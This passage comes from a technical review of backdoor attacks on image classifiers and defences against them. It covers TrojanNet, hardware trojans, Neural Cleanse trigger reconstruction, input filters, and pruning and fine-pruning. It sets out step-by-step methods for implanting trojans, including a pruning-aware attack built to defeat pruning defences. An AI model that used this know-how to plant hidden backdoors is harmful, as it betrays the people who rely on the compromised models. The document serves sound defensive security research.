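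Here $y_{\text{trojan}}$ and $y_{\text{origin}}$ are the outputs of TrojanNet and the victim, and $\alpha$, between 0.5 and 1, is the weight given to TrojanNet. Softmax turns the results into probabilities, and $\tau$ keeps the network's confidence believable. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.7. On an ordinary picture TrojanNet outputs only zeros, so each of the victim's scores is multiplied by 0.3 and their order stays the same. When the trigger is present and TrojanNet outputs 1 for the target label and 0 for the others, the target's combined score is at least 0.7 and every other label's is at most 0.3.

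Tang and colleagues report that the attack succeeded 100% of the time, did not reduce accuracy on the original task, and evaded the leading detection methods of the time. The formula also implies that deleting TrojanNet would restore the victim's original ranking of the labels. Pruning the victim's own neurons would leave the trojan untouched, because TrojanNet reads the pixels directly and joins the victim only at the output. The trojaning attack has no separate part to delete, since the retrained weights serve both the normal task and the trojan.

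A hardware trojan leaves even the network's structure alone. Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, alter the chip that runs the network. Their attacker works somewhere in the chip's supply chain, for instance at the factory, and knows the network's design and weights but not its training or test data. The attack has four steps:

1. Choose an input as the trigger and a layer to attack.
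2. Run the trigger through the network and record the activations it produces around that layer.
3. Calculate which neurons in the layer most influence the output, and how far a few of them would have to change to produce the wanted label.
4. Add circuitry that recognises the trigger's activations and makes those changes.

In tests on handwritten digits with seven-layer networks, the attacker had to alter an average of only 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth hidden layer. But this attack's trigger was one selected input, whereas the trojaning attack's trigger is a stamp that works on many pictures.

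| Method | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs | What a defender could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label poisoning (BadNets) | Training examples and, through training, the weights of every layer | Control of the training | The training data, if available; weights and activations |
| Trojaning attack | Weights after the chosen neuron's layer | The finished network | Weights, ideally alongside the original's; activations |
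| Added module (TrojanNet) | The structure: 32 extra neurons and a merging layer | The finished network and a chance to add parts to it | The structure |
| Hardware trojan | The circuit | A place in the supply chain; the network's design and weights | The chip |

A defender who has the original network can detect the retraining by comparing it with the trojaned one, because the early layers will match exactly and the later ones will not. This difference doesn't prove an attack, since people also retrain later layers for legitimate reasons.

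Without the original network for comparison, the weights give little sign of a trojan. Jin and colleagues describe a study that found no significant difference between the weight distributions of clean and trojaned networks. Activations may be more informative. *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (2021) treats two neurons as linked if their activations are highly correlated, even if no connection joins them, and looks for abnormal patterns in the resulting graph. Tang and colleagues suggest computing the input pattern that activates each hidden neuron most strongly. This pattern should be small for a trojan neuron, because a small trigger is enough to activate it.

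### Two meanings of "redundant"

Explanations of why trojans fit into networks, and why pruning sometimes fails to remove them, often refer to redundant neurons. "Redundant" has two meanings, which lead to different predictions about pruning.

One sense of "redundant" is spare capacity: neurons that do little or nothing on clean inputs. Neuron C in the toy network, for example, outputs zero whenever the corner pixel is dark. *Neural Cleanse* uses the word this way when it describes fine-pruning as removing "redundant neurons less useful for normal classification". If a trojan occupies spare capacity, a defender can prune it away with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

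The other is redundant pathways, meaning many neurons that carry the same signal. Suppose the toy network has ten copies of neuron C, and each adds 0.45 to the "speed limit" score when the corner is bright. Neuron B already contributes 0.5 to that score, and the score for "stop sign" is 1.5. Any three copies are enough to change the label, because they raise the "speed limit" score to 1.85, while two raise it only to 1.4. The defender therefore has to remove eight of the ten copies to stop the trojan.

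A trojan can have both properties. All ten copies are idle when the corner is dark, so a defender who prunes the least active neurons would remove them all without lowering clean accuracy. With redundant pathways, the defender has to remove more neurons, but removing them lowers clean accuracy only if some of them also help process clean inputs.

### One per cent against thirty

*Neural Cleanse* reports what looks like a case of redundant pathways in a network that recognises 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The network contains a BadNets backdoor triggered by a small white square in the corner of the image, and its second-to-last layer has 512 neurons. The researchers ranked these neurons by how much their activations differed between clean images and images with the trigger, then ran two tests.

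In the first test, they kept only the top 1% of the neurons, about five, and set the rest to zero. The trigger still worked, as it did in their other backdoored networks. In the second, they disabled neurons in order, starting with the highest-ranked. This time they ranked the neurons with a reverse-engineered trigger, since a defender would not have the real one. They had to disable about 30% of the layer, or roughly 150 neurons, to bring the attack success rate close to zero, which also reduced clean accuracy by 5.06%.

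*Neural Cleanse* attributes the gap to "massive redundancy in neural pathways". It infers that lower-ranked neurons can still help trigger the backdoor after the top 1% are removed. It cites *Network Trimming* for support, but that paper's count of mostly idle neurons measures spare capacity and does not show that several neurons carry the same signal. *Neural Cleanse* does not report a more direct test, such as disabling the top 1% and checking whether the next 1% could trigger the backdoor alone.

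The two tests are also hard to compare directly, because keeping only five neurons removes nearly all the evidence for the correct label. Those five might not be enough to produce the attacker's label in the intact network. The second test leaves most of the neurons that support the correct label in place, at least at first, so it gives better evidence that the trigger's signal extends well beyond the top five.

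Many of these neurons probably also help the network classify clean images. The top 1% had an average activation of 42.86 on clean images, compared with 304.05 on images with the original trigger. *Neural Cleanse* does not give the average for the whole layer, so 42.86 may be comparatively low, but it shows that at least some of these neurons are active on clean images. The drop in clean accuracy also suggests that at least some of the 150 disabled neurons were useful on those images.

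The 30% figure applies to one layer of one network. When the researchers pruned the last convolutional layer instead, they needed to remove no more than 8% of the neurons in each of their four BadNets networks to bring attack success below 1%. Clean accuracy fell by less than 0.8%.

The difference may come from how the layers connect. In the traffic-sign network, the last convolutional layer has 128 channels, and each of the 512 neurons in the next layer receives input from all of them. A few channels that detect the trigger can therefore pass the signal to hundreds of neurons. The size of the layer may matter too. One of the face recognisers has only 160 neurons in its second-to-last layer, and pruning there had reduced clean accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4% by the time attack success fell to 1.6%. The researchers attribute this to the layer's small size, which they say leaves the neurons used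 by the backdoor heavily mixed with those used for normal recognition.

### Whether trojans travel through redundant neurons

Jin and colleagues state in their abstract that neural networks contain many redundant neurons and that attackers exploit this to hide trojans. They support the claim with theory, mainly the universal approximation theorem, and cite no measurements of neurons. According to the theorem, a network with at least one hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. They also compare a network to a sum of many bell curves, where adding one false curve with a large weight distorts the sum in one place. They see a trojan as a similar local distortion.

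The theorem shows that some network can combine normal behaviour with a hidden rule, but not that a particular trained network has idle neurons or that retraining would put a trojan in them. The survey also argues that the function of some neurons is hard to identify, but those neurons may still be essential. The survey itself later lists as an open problem that researchers cannot fully explain why trojans can be injected into networks.

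Not every kind of trojan needs redundant neurons. TrojanNet adds its own 32 neurons, so it would work on a victim network with no spare capacity. Clements and Lao choose neurons for their influence on the output, whether or not those neurons are idle.

The trojaning attacker picks the best-connected neuron, whether or not it is idle. Liu and colleagues did not report how active neuron 81 is on ordinary faces, so it is unknown whether their main example uses an idle neuron or a busy one. They say the attack reserves only a few neurons and leaves most free for normal work, but this describes the intention behind the design. *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (2023) similarly describes trojans in general as having one or a few hidden neurons that respond so strongly to the trigger that they overpower the others.

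The finished trojan may well have redundant pathways in the layers after the chosen neuron, even though the attacker started from a single neuron. Neuron 81 feeds all 4,096 neurons in the next layer, and retraining can adjust every one of those connections. Nothing in the procedure confines the signal to a narrow path.

Two results fit this idea. When Liu and colleagues built their attack around an unresponsive random neuron, it still worked on almost half of the original faces. When *Neural Cleanse* pruned 30% of the second-to-last layer of a trojaned face recogniser, the original trigger still worked on most pictures. Neither result shows how many neurons carry the signal, and the second has other possible explanations.

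*Neural Cleanse* also measured activations in the second-to-last layer of two trojaned face recognisers that Liu and colleagues had supplied. The top 1% of neurons had an average activation of 2.14 on clean images and 17.11 with the original trigger in one network, and 1.20 and 13.97 in the other. As in the traffic-sign network, the neurons that respond most to the trigger are not all inactive on clean images. But the top 1% is only about 40 neurons, and a few active ones could raise the average above zero even if most were inactive. Finding out how much of the trojan uses spare capacity would require recording each neuron separately on clean images and comparing it with the rest of the layer.

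## The view that targeting neurons makes trojans hard to filter and prune

*Neural Cleanse* is the source of the activation measurements on the two shared face recognisers, and the main source for the view that building a trojan around chosen neurons makes it harder to remove. The paper compares six infected networks. The researchers made four of them with the BadNets recipe: one that reads handwritten digits, one that recognises German traffic signs, and two face recognisers trained on the YouTube Face and PubFig collections. Their trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, covering roughly 1% of the image. The other two were the versions of VGG-Face that Liu and colleagues had trojaned, one with a square trigger and one with a watermark of text and a symbol. Each of these triggers covers 7% of the image. The square worked on 99.9% of the paper's test images and the watermark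 on 97.6%.

The researchers concluded that the trojaning attack disturbs many neurons besides the chosen ones, in ways that are hard to predict. They argued that this makes the trigger harder to reconstruct and the trojan harder to filter or prune. Both of their defences require a reconstructed trigger, so the argument depends on how good the reconstruction is.

### Finding the target label

The defender has the suspect network and some correctly labelled clean inputs, but knows neither the trigger nor the target label. *Neural Cleanse* relies on the fact that a trigger forces the same label on almost any input. In an infected network, forcing the target label on every picture should therefore take a much smaller change than forcing any other label. The defender looks for the smallest pattern that forces each label in turn.

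A pattern consists of colours, $\Delta$, and a mask, $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. Applying it to an image $x$ gives

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $c$ is the colour channel. A mask value of 1 replaces the pixel, 0 leaves it alone, and a value in between blends the two. For the label $y_t$, the defender uses gradient descent to find

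$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over a set of clean images. $A(x,m,\Delta)$ is the image with the pattern on it and $f$ is the network's output. The loss $\ell$ is large when that output is far from $y_t$. The second term, $|m|$, is the sum of all the mask values and measures the size of the pattern. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two aims, and the search adjusts it along the way so that the finished pattern forces the label on more than 99% of the clean images.

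The attacker's own trigger is one pattern that forces the target label $t$, so the smallest such pattern can be no larger than the trigger. *Neural Cleanse* writes this as

$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \;\le\; |T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i\neq t}\,\delta_{\forall\to i}$$

where $|T_t|$ is the size of the trigger and $\delta_{\forall\to i}$ is the smallest change that turns every input into label $i$. The left-hand inequality follows from the definitions, provided the trigger works on practically every input. The right-hand one is an expectation about how attackers behave, since an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed will prefer a small trigger. Neither requires the smallest pattern to resemble the attacker's trigger.

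The defender now has one pattern per label and checks whether any is suspiciously small. The test uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their median. A label's anomaly index is the distance of its pattern's size from the median, divided by 1.4826 times the MAD. Suppose five labels have patterns of sizes 95, 100, 105, 110 and 20. The median is 100, the distances are 5, 0, 5, 10 and 80, and the MAD is 5. The last label's index is 80 / (1.4826 × 5), or about 10.8, while none of the others exceeds 1.4. *Neural Cleanse* flags any label whose pattern is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2.

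A full search of a trojaned face recogniser with 2,622 labels could take up to 17 days. The researchers therefore stopped each label's search early, once the pattern sizes gave a rough ranking. They finished the search only for the labels with the smallest patterns and for a random sample of the rest, which they needed to estimate the normal spread of sizes.

This method detected both trojaned face recognisers, so choosing neurons did not hide the trojans from a defender who was looking for them. All six infected networks had an index above 3, and all of their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The method flagged the target label and one innocent label in the network with the square trigger, and only the target label in the network with the watermark. In the YouTube Face network, which had a patch-trigger backdoor, it flagged 23 innocent labels.

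A simpler check may also expose the trojaned networks. Liu and colleagues proposed looking for a surplus of errors on the target label, and they report this pattern in the face recogniser and their other trojaned models. *Neural Cleanse* reports that the check consistently failed on a traffic-sign network with a patch-trigger backdoor, but does not report trying it on the two trojaned networks. The face recogniser provides more errors to examine. With the square trigger, its clean accuracy is 70.8%, so it makes about 2,900 mistakes per 10,000 pictures, compared with about 350 for the traffic-sign network.

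### Smaller triggers in the wrong place

The search finds different things in the trojaned networks than in the others. Sizes in the table are sums of mask values, so a fully covered pixel counts as 1.

| Network | Attacker's trigger | Reconstructed trigger | Reconstructed as share of attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (BadNets) | 16 | 12.0 | 75% |
| Traffic signs (BadNets) | 16 | 14.7 | 92% |
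| YouTube Face (BadNets) | 25 | 22.8 | 91% |
| PubFig (BadNets) | 576 | 171.1 | 30% |
| Trojaned, square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 9% |
| Trojaned, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 16% |

In the four BadNets networks, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same corner as the real one and looked roughly like it. In the trojaned networks, it appeared elsewhere in the image and looked different. The reconstructed square was at least ten times smaller than the original and the reconstructed watermark about six times smaller, although *Neural Cleanse* describes both as at least an order of magnitude smaller.

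All six reconstructions worked on more than 97.5% of images, so a defender who tests one on the network has no reason to doubt it. Their compactness even helps detection, because the detection test flags unusually small patterns. The reconstruction becomes a problem when the defender uses it to identify the neurons the trojan depends on.

### Filtering inputs

A filter leaves the network as it is and rejects suspicious inputs. The *Neural Cleanse* filter works in three steps:

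1. Compare the activations for clean images with those for images carrying the reconstructed trigger, and pick the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that differ most.
2. Measure the average activation of this group on clean inputs and set a threshold that few of them exceed.
3. Reject any new input that pushes the average above the threshold.

The researchers tested the filter on equal numbers of clean images and images with the attacker's real trigger. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed less than 1.63% of triggered images in each of the BadNets networks, but 4.3% in one trojaned network and 28.5% in the other. The text of *Neural Cleanse* does not specify which figure belongs to which trigger. When the threshold was set to reject fewer clean images, the filter missed many more triggered images in the trojaned networks.

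The computed triggers look like patches of coloured noise, but a noisy appearance is not enough to defeat the filter. The researchers repeated the BadNets attack on all four tasks with a square of randomly coloured pixels in place of the white one. At the same rate of false alarms, the filter missed fewer than 0.01% of these triggers. This strengthens the case that something about the trojaning attack itself makes its triggers hard to filter.

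### Pruning with a reconstructed trigger

*Neural Cleanse* reports that the accuracy of its traffic-sign network dropped rapidly under Kang Liu and colleagues' pruning procedure. The paper's own method prunes neurons in the second-to-last layer, starting with those that respond most to the reconstructed trigger, and stops when that trigger no longer works.

In the traffic-sign network, removing 30% of the layer almost eliminated the backdoor. The real and reconstructed triggers lost their effect at about the same pace, so the defender could safely use the reconstructed trigger to monitor the real one. In the trojaned network with the square trigger, removing the same share of the same layer cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked on 87.3% of images, down from 99.9%.

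This failure would mislead a defender, who has only the reconstructed trigger to test with. The test would suggest that the pruning was almost finished, even though removing about 1,200 of the layer's 4,096 neurons had little effect on the attack.

*Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022) describes the same method with a different stopping rule, in which the defender prunes until clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount. The defender no longer needs the reconstructed trigger to decide when to stop, but still uses it to decide the order in which to prune neurons, and so may reach the accuracy limit by pruning the wrong ones.

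Pruning the BadNets networks worked better at the last convolutional layer than at the second-to-last layer. *Neural Cleanse* reports no corresponding result for the trojaned networks, and its pruning figures for them cover only the square trigger. The fairest comparison is therefore at the second-to-last layer, where the same procedure almost eliminated one backdoor but barely affected the trojan.

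### Weaker activation or different neurons

The researchers attribute the failure of pruning to a mismatch in activations. They recorded the average activation of the top 1% of neurons on clean images, with the real trigger, and with the reconstructed trigger. In the appendix, they also list the top 1% of neurons for each trigger and divide the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The score ranges from 0, when the lists share no neurons, to 1, when they are identical.

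| Network | Clean | Reconstructed trigger | Real trigger | Reconstructed ÷ real | Overlap of the two lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 | 0.89 | 0.807 |
| Traffic signs | 42.86 | 270.11 | 304.05 | 0.89 | 0.892 |
| YouTube Face | 137.21 | 1,003.56 | 1,172.29 | 0.86 | 0.583 |
| PubFig | 5.38 | 19.28 | 25.88 | 0.74 | 0.775 |
| Trojaned, square | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.11 | 0.47 | 0.104 |
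| Trojaned, watermark | 1.20 | 6.93 | 13.97 | 0.50 | 0.117 |

In the trojaned networks, the reconstructed trigger excites the backdoor neurons only about half as much as the real trigger does, while in the traffic-sign network it reaches 89% of the real trigger's level. These neurons are partly active even without a trigger. If we count only the rise above that clean level, the gap widens slightly, and the reconstruction achieves 40% of the real trigger's effect in the network with the square trigger, 45% in the one with the watermark and 87% in the traffic-sign network.

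However, weaker activation alone would not defeat either defence. In the three-pixel toy network, any corner-pixel brightness above 0.5 turns a stop sign into a speed-limit sign. Just above 0.5, neuron C's activation is about 1, compared with 3 for the full trigger. A defender who reconstructed this weaker trigger would still see C respond while the other neurons stayed the same, so they would prune C and remove the backdoor. A filter that monitored C would catch the real trigger more easily than the reconstructed one, because the real trigger activates C more strongly.

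The overlap scores explain the failures better. The second-to-last layer of the face recogniser has 4,096 neurons, so each list contains about 41. An overlap of 0.104 or 0.117 means the lists share only eight or nine. That is far more than the average of less than one that two random lists would share, but the defender's list still misses about 32 of the real trigger's top neurons. PubFig is the best BadNets comparison because its second-to-last layer is the same size, and its two lists share about 36 neurons. The other three BadNets scores are less reliable because 1% of those layers is five neurons or fewer.

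A mismatch of this kind misleads the defender. Suppose, for example, that four neurons are inactive on clean inputs and that each adds its activation to the target label's score. The network predicts the target label whenever their activations total more than 8.

| Neuron | Activation, real trigger | Activation, reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 2 |
| Q | 7 | 1 |
| R | 5 | 6 |
| S | 0 | 7 |
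| Total | 20 | 16 |

The defender ranks the neurons by their response to the reconstructed trigger and removes S first. The reconstructed trigger's total falls to 9, which is still enough for it to work. Removing R as well lowers the total to 3, and the reconstructed trigger stops working. But the real trigger still has a total of 15 from P and Q. A filter based on S and R also does badly, because the real trigger raises their average to only 2.5, compared with 6.5 for the reconstructed one, and some clean inputs in a real network might also reach 2.5.

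The main text of *Neural Cleanse* is more optimistic than its appendix. It concludes from the activations that the real and reconstructed triggers activate the same backdoor-related neurons. The reconstructed trigger does raise the activation of the real trigger's neurons, to nearly four times their clean level with the square and nearly six times with the watermark. But most of the neurons that respond most strongly to the reconstructed trigger are different ones, and those are the neurons that the defender prunes and monitors.

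### Whether the targeting is to blame

The researchers attribute the mismatch to the attack's design. In building a strong link between a trigger and particular neurons, the attacker inevitably affects other neurons too. A wide range of patterns can therefore set off the trojan, and the search finds the smallest of them instead of the attacker's trigger.

This is plausible, because the chosen neuron's signal can spread throughout the next layer, the layer that *Neural Cleanse* pruned. The retrained network may then have several routes to the target label, with the attacker's trigger using one and the reconstructed trigger another. The pruning result is consistent with this, because pruning mostly disabled the reconstructed trigger but left the attacker's trigger working.

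However, the researchers inferred the side effects from the mismatch and did not measure them separately. They did not compare the trojaned networks with the original VGG-Face neuron by neuron, which would have shown how far the other neurons had changed. They also did not retrain the same layers of the same network with a plain white square, which would have shown whether the mismatch depends on computing the trigger from chosen neurons.

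Without that second test, other parts of the attack, such as the retraining data, could be responsible. The trojaning attacker has a single reconstructed image for each label, with and without the trigger, whereas the BadNets networks learned from thousands of real photographs. With so few examples, the network has less opportunity to learn which patterns should not lead to the target label. Retraining a finished network on such data might leave a similarly loose trigger even if the attacker selected no neurons. The trojaned and BadNets networks also differ in trigger size and in other ways unrelated to the choice of neurons.

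The small size of a reconstructed trigger does not by itself explain why pruning fails. In the PubFig network, the reconstructed trigger was also much smaller than the real one, at less than a third of its size, but the two relied on largely the same neurons, and pruning worked.

### Cleaning the picture first

A defender can also alter every input slightly before it reaches the network, hoping to damage the trigger more than the picture. Liu and colleagues tested two such methods on their face recogniser. Both come from feature squeezing, a defence that other researchers had designed against small disturbances that fool unmodified networks. Liu and colleagues proposed, reasonably, that a method fails if it lowers the attack success rate only as much as clean accuracy, because users will not accept a large loss of accuracy.

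The first method reduces the number of colours. An ordinary image uses 8 bits per colour channel, which allows 256 levels. Using 3 bits allows 8 levels, and using 1 bit allows 2.

| Bits per channel | Clean accuracy | Success, original faces | Success, external faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (unchanged) | 71.75% | 83.65% | 100% |
| 3 | 69.4% | 86.4% | 100% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 92.55% | 100% |
| 1 | 30.4% | 96.65% | 100% |

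Reducing the colours made the attack more successful. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned the trigger's pattern during retraining. The drop in clean accuracy suggests that a face with fewer colours also provides weaker evidence for the correct name, which makes it easier for the trigger to change the network's answer.

The second method, median smoothing, replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels in a small square window around it. This removes fine detail, and larger windows remove more.

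| Window | Clean accuracy | Success, original faces | Success, external faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.95% | 86.2% | 100% |
| 2 × 2 | 67.75% | 75.5% | 100% |
| 3 × 3 | 67.35% | 72.2% | 100% |
| 4 × 4 | 65.95% | 66.95% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 65.4% | 62.65% | 100% |
| 6 × 6 | 64.2% | 57.9% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 | 62.8% | 55.1% | 99% |
| 8 × 8 | 59.9% | 52.1% | 98% |

Liu and colleagues describe the declines in attack success and clean accuracy as similar, but on original faces attack success fell much more. With the largest window, it fell by 34.1 percentage points, while clean accuracy fell by 9.05. The smaller windows gave the defender a better trade-off. A 4 × 4 window reduced attack success by 19.25 points and accuracy by 3 points. By Liu and colleagues' own standard, smoothing worked to some extent.

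Smoothing did so even though the researchers had prepared this network to resist it. During retraining, they had added blurred ordinary images with wrong labels, so that smoothing would also reduce clean accuracy and discourage users from applying it. Adding these images had itself lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points. The researchers do not report how smoothing affects a trojaned network retrained without the blurred images, so it is unknown how much the images help the attacker.

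Smoothing is still far from a complete defence. Even with the largest window, the trigger worked on more than half of the original faces and on 98% of external ones, so smoothing would do little to stop an intruder whose face is not in the training data. The tests show that a neuron-targeted trojan can survive simple cleaning of the input. They included no patch-trigger backdoor for comparison, so they don't show whether the choice of neurons helped it survive.

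### Filters without a reconstructed trigger

Researchers have tested at least two other filters on the shared face recognisers, and both did well, which suggests that neuron-targeted trojans are not hard to filter in general.

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, built a filter that looks for a part of the picture with too much influence on the network's answer. For each input, it finds the region that contributes most to the answer and pastes it onto 100 clean pictures. If most of them then get the same answer, the region may be a trigger. A large region could also change the answer by covering the face, so the filter repeats the test with random noise in place of the region's content. If the region is a trigger, its content changes many answers, but the network remains confident about the pictures when noise covers the same area.

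Chou and colleagues tested the filter on the network with the square trigger, using 400 faces from outside the training data. The trigger worked on 368 of them, and the filter caught 365 (99.2%) of those while rejecting 0.3% of clean pictures. On a road-sign network with a BadNets backdoor, the same filter caught 85.0% of the successful attacks and rejected 13.1% of clean pictures. This reverses the ranking in *Neural Cleanse*, but it does not show that neuron-targeted trojans are easier to filter. They attribute the weaker result to the road-sign network's design, which gives only a coarse map of the influential regions.

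*CLEANN* (Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues, 2020) describes the second filter and repeats the view that most defences do worse on the complex triggers of the trojaning attack. The filter learns what ordinary inputs look like from clean, unlabelled images alone. One part compares the fine detail in small blocks of each input image with that of clean images, and the other does the same for activations in the second-to-last layer. The filter treats anything it cannot rebuild accurately from clean examples as suspicious.

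The filter reduced attack success to 0% for both trojaned networks. Clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points for the square and 2 points for the watermark. Attack success also fell to 0% on two BadNets networks with a white square as the trigger, and to 1.7% for a Firefox logo on traffic signs. The filter can also suppress the suspicious part of the input and rerun the network. This recovered the correct name for 70.1% of faces with the square trigger and 41.4% of faces with the watermark, which covers more of the face.

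The watermark result is less impressive than it seems, because the trigger had worked on only 58.6% of the test pictures before the defence. *Neural Cleanse* reports that the trigger worked 97.6% of the time on the shared watermark network. The choice of pictures may explain the difference, since Liu and colleagues found that a watermark trigger worked on 59.1% of original faces and 100% of external ones.

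The search that ties a trigger to a neuron also fills the trigger with sharp, unnatural detail. Javaheripi and colleagues found far more of this detail in pictures with the watermark than in clean ones, so a filter can look for it without knowing anything about the trojan's neurons. The poor filtering results in *Neural Cleanse* therefore apply to filters that use a reconstructed trigger to choose which neurons to watch. The paper's pruning method also relies on a reconstructed trigger, but examining the picture does not solve the problem there, because the defender still has to decide which neurons to remove.

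## The view that any attacker who anticipates pruning can defeat it

Kang Liu and colleagues argue that pruning works only while triggered inputs and clean inputs use different neurons. An attacker who expects pruning can train a network in which both kinds of input use the same neurons, so the defender cannot remove the backdoor without making the network worse at its normal task. This explanation does not depend on how the attacker made the trigger. If it is right, a backdoor triggered by a pair of sunglasses or a Post-it note can be as hard to prune as one whose trigger was computed from the network's own neurons.

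### Three backdoors that pruning weakens

The researchers first tested pruning on three backdoors from an attacker who had not prepared for it. Each follows an earlier published attack, and each network learned its backdoor from poisoned training data.

| | Faces | Spoken digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A pair of sunglasses | A noise pattern | A Post-it note |
| Intended answer | One chosen person | The next digit | Any wrong type of sign |
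| Poisoned examples | 180 people with the sunglasses added | 300 recordings added to 3,000 | A stamped copy of every image |
| Clean accuracy before pruning | 97.8% | 99% | 85% |
| Attack success before pruning | 99% | 77% | 98% |
| Attack success after pruning | 0% | 13% | 35% |

The defender stopped pruning once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. The traffic-sign attack still succeeded 35% of the time, partly because the backdoor has no target label, so any wrong answer on a stamped sign counts as a success.

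Attack success dropped sharply only after the defender had removed between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, when clean accuracy was still close to its original level. This fits the three phases of pruning. Most of the layer's neurons were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, so the attack kept working until pruning reached the neurons that only the trigger activates.

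The defence works only if pruning removes the backdoor neurons before the useful ones, because the defender's only signal to stop is a drop in clean accuracy.

### Making both behaviours share neurons

Kang Liu and colleagues argue that a network able to learn a hidden rule without getting worse at its normal task must have capacity to spare. Their pruning-aware attack shows that this capacity need not lie in separate, idle neurons. The attack has four steps:

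1. Train the network on clean data.
2. Remove the neurons that are dormant on clean inputs.
3. Train the smaller network on poisoned data. If it cannot learn both the normal task and the backdoor, put a neuron back and train again.
4. Put all the removed neurons back, with lower biases so that they stay silent on clean inputs.

The last step is necessary because the user specified the network's design and would notice missing neurons. The restored neurons keep the weights they would have had in an honestly trained network, where they would also have been dormant, so they give no sign of tampering. A defender who prunes the least active neurons first will spend the early rounds removing these decoys, which the backdoor never used.

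In the resulting face network, about 84% of neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both clean and triggered inputs, and both kinds of input activated the rest. The attack confined all activity to about 3% of the layer in the traffic-sign network and 15% in the speech network.

Sharing neurons had almost no downside for the attacker on faces and speech. On traffic signs, the attack succeeded 89.9% of the time before any defence, compared with 99.1% for the ordinary backdoor. Kang Liu and colleagues' figures also show clean accuracy on traffic signs dropping from 84.9% to 82.0%, although they describe clean accuracy as unchanged in all three networks.

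Pruning then failed in a different way on each network. On the face network, clean accuracy fell first while the trigger kept working, and by the time attack success dropped, clean accuracy was below 23%. On the speech network, clean accuracy and attack success fell together. Reducing attack success to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary backdoor. On the traffic sign network, clean accuracy fell while attack success stayed high.

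This attacker also selects neurons, but by their activity on clean inputs, which is the measure the defender uses. The trojaning attack uses the strength of their incoming weights instead. Measuring activity requires clean inputs, and Kang Liu and colleagues assume the attacker has the whole training set.

### How a busy neuron can carry a hidden signal

If clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons, the network must distinguish them in some other way, possibly by how strongly those neurons activate. A ReLU neuron can output any number from zero upwards, so later layers can treat a moderate value as ordinary evidence and a very high one as the trigger. The altered toy network, in which neuron B also reads the corner pixel, works this way. B is active whether the corner is dark or bright, so a list of active neurons would be the same in both cases.

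Kang Liu and colleagues also suggest that a backdoor could suppress neurons that clean inputs activate. In the toy network, suppose the attacker disconnects neuron C and gives neuron A a weight of −2 on the corner pixel. On a stop sign with a dark corner, A's activation is 1.5, as before. With a bright corner, A's total becomes 2 − 0.5 − 2 = −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. "Stop sign" now scores 0 and "speed limit" still scores 0.5, so the network gives the wrong answer even though no neuron has become more active. Pruning A would leave the network unable to recognise any stop sign.

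In both cases, a defender with only clean inputs sees an ordinary, useful neuron. The researchers propose these as possible ways the sharing works. Their measurements show that the two kinds of input activate the same neurons, but not which mechanism the trained networks use.

### Why pruning and fine-tuning complement each other

Fine-tuning on clean data has the opposite weakness to pruning. Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. For a ReLU neuron with total $z$ and output $a$, the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the weight $w_j$ on input $x_j$ is

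$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\cdot \mathbf{1}[z>0]\cdot x_j$$

The middle factor is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. If a neuron is inactive on every clean input, the gradient for its incoming weights is zero, so they stay as the attacker left them. Its outgoing weights do not change either, because their gradients are proportional to $a$, which is also zero, so clean retraining cannot alter a backdoor contained entirely in such neurons.

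Pruning removes exactly those neurons. If the attacker has instead moved the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs activate, pruning removes only decoys, but fine-tuning can change the backdoor neurons because they are active on clean inputs. An attacker who avoids one step is therefore exposed to the other. Each cell in the next table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success. The starting success rates differ slightly from those in the pruning test.

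| Network and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 97.8% / 100% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.8% / 0% |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 97.4% / 99.8% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.7% / 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 99.0% / 77.0% | 99.0% / 43.5% | 98.8% / 2.0% |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 98.8% / 78.0% | 98.8% / 52.0% | 98.6% / 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 84.9% / 99.1% | 85.7% / 92.1% | 87.3% / 28.8% |
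| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 82.0% / 89.9% | 87.2% / 41.9% | 87.4% / 36.6% |

Fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning in every row and never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. The largest gain was against the ordinary traffic-sign backdoor, which fine-tuning alone barely affected, as expected from the argument about dormant neurons.

The first row does not fit that argument. Fine-tuning alone eliminated the ordinary sunglasses backdoor, which it should not have been able to do if the backdoor neurons were inactive on clean faces. Either those neurons were at least somewhat active on clean faces, or changes elsewhere in the network outweighed their effect.

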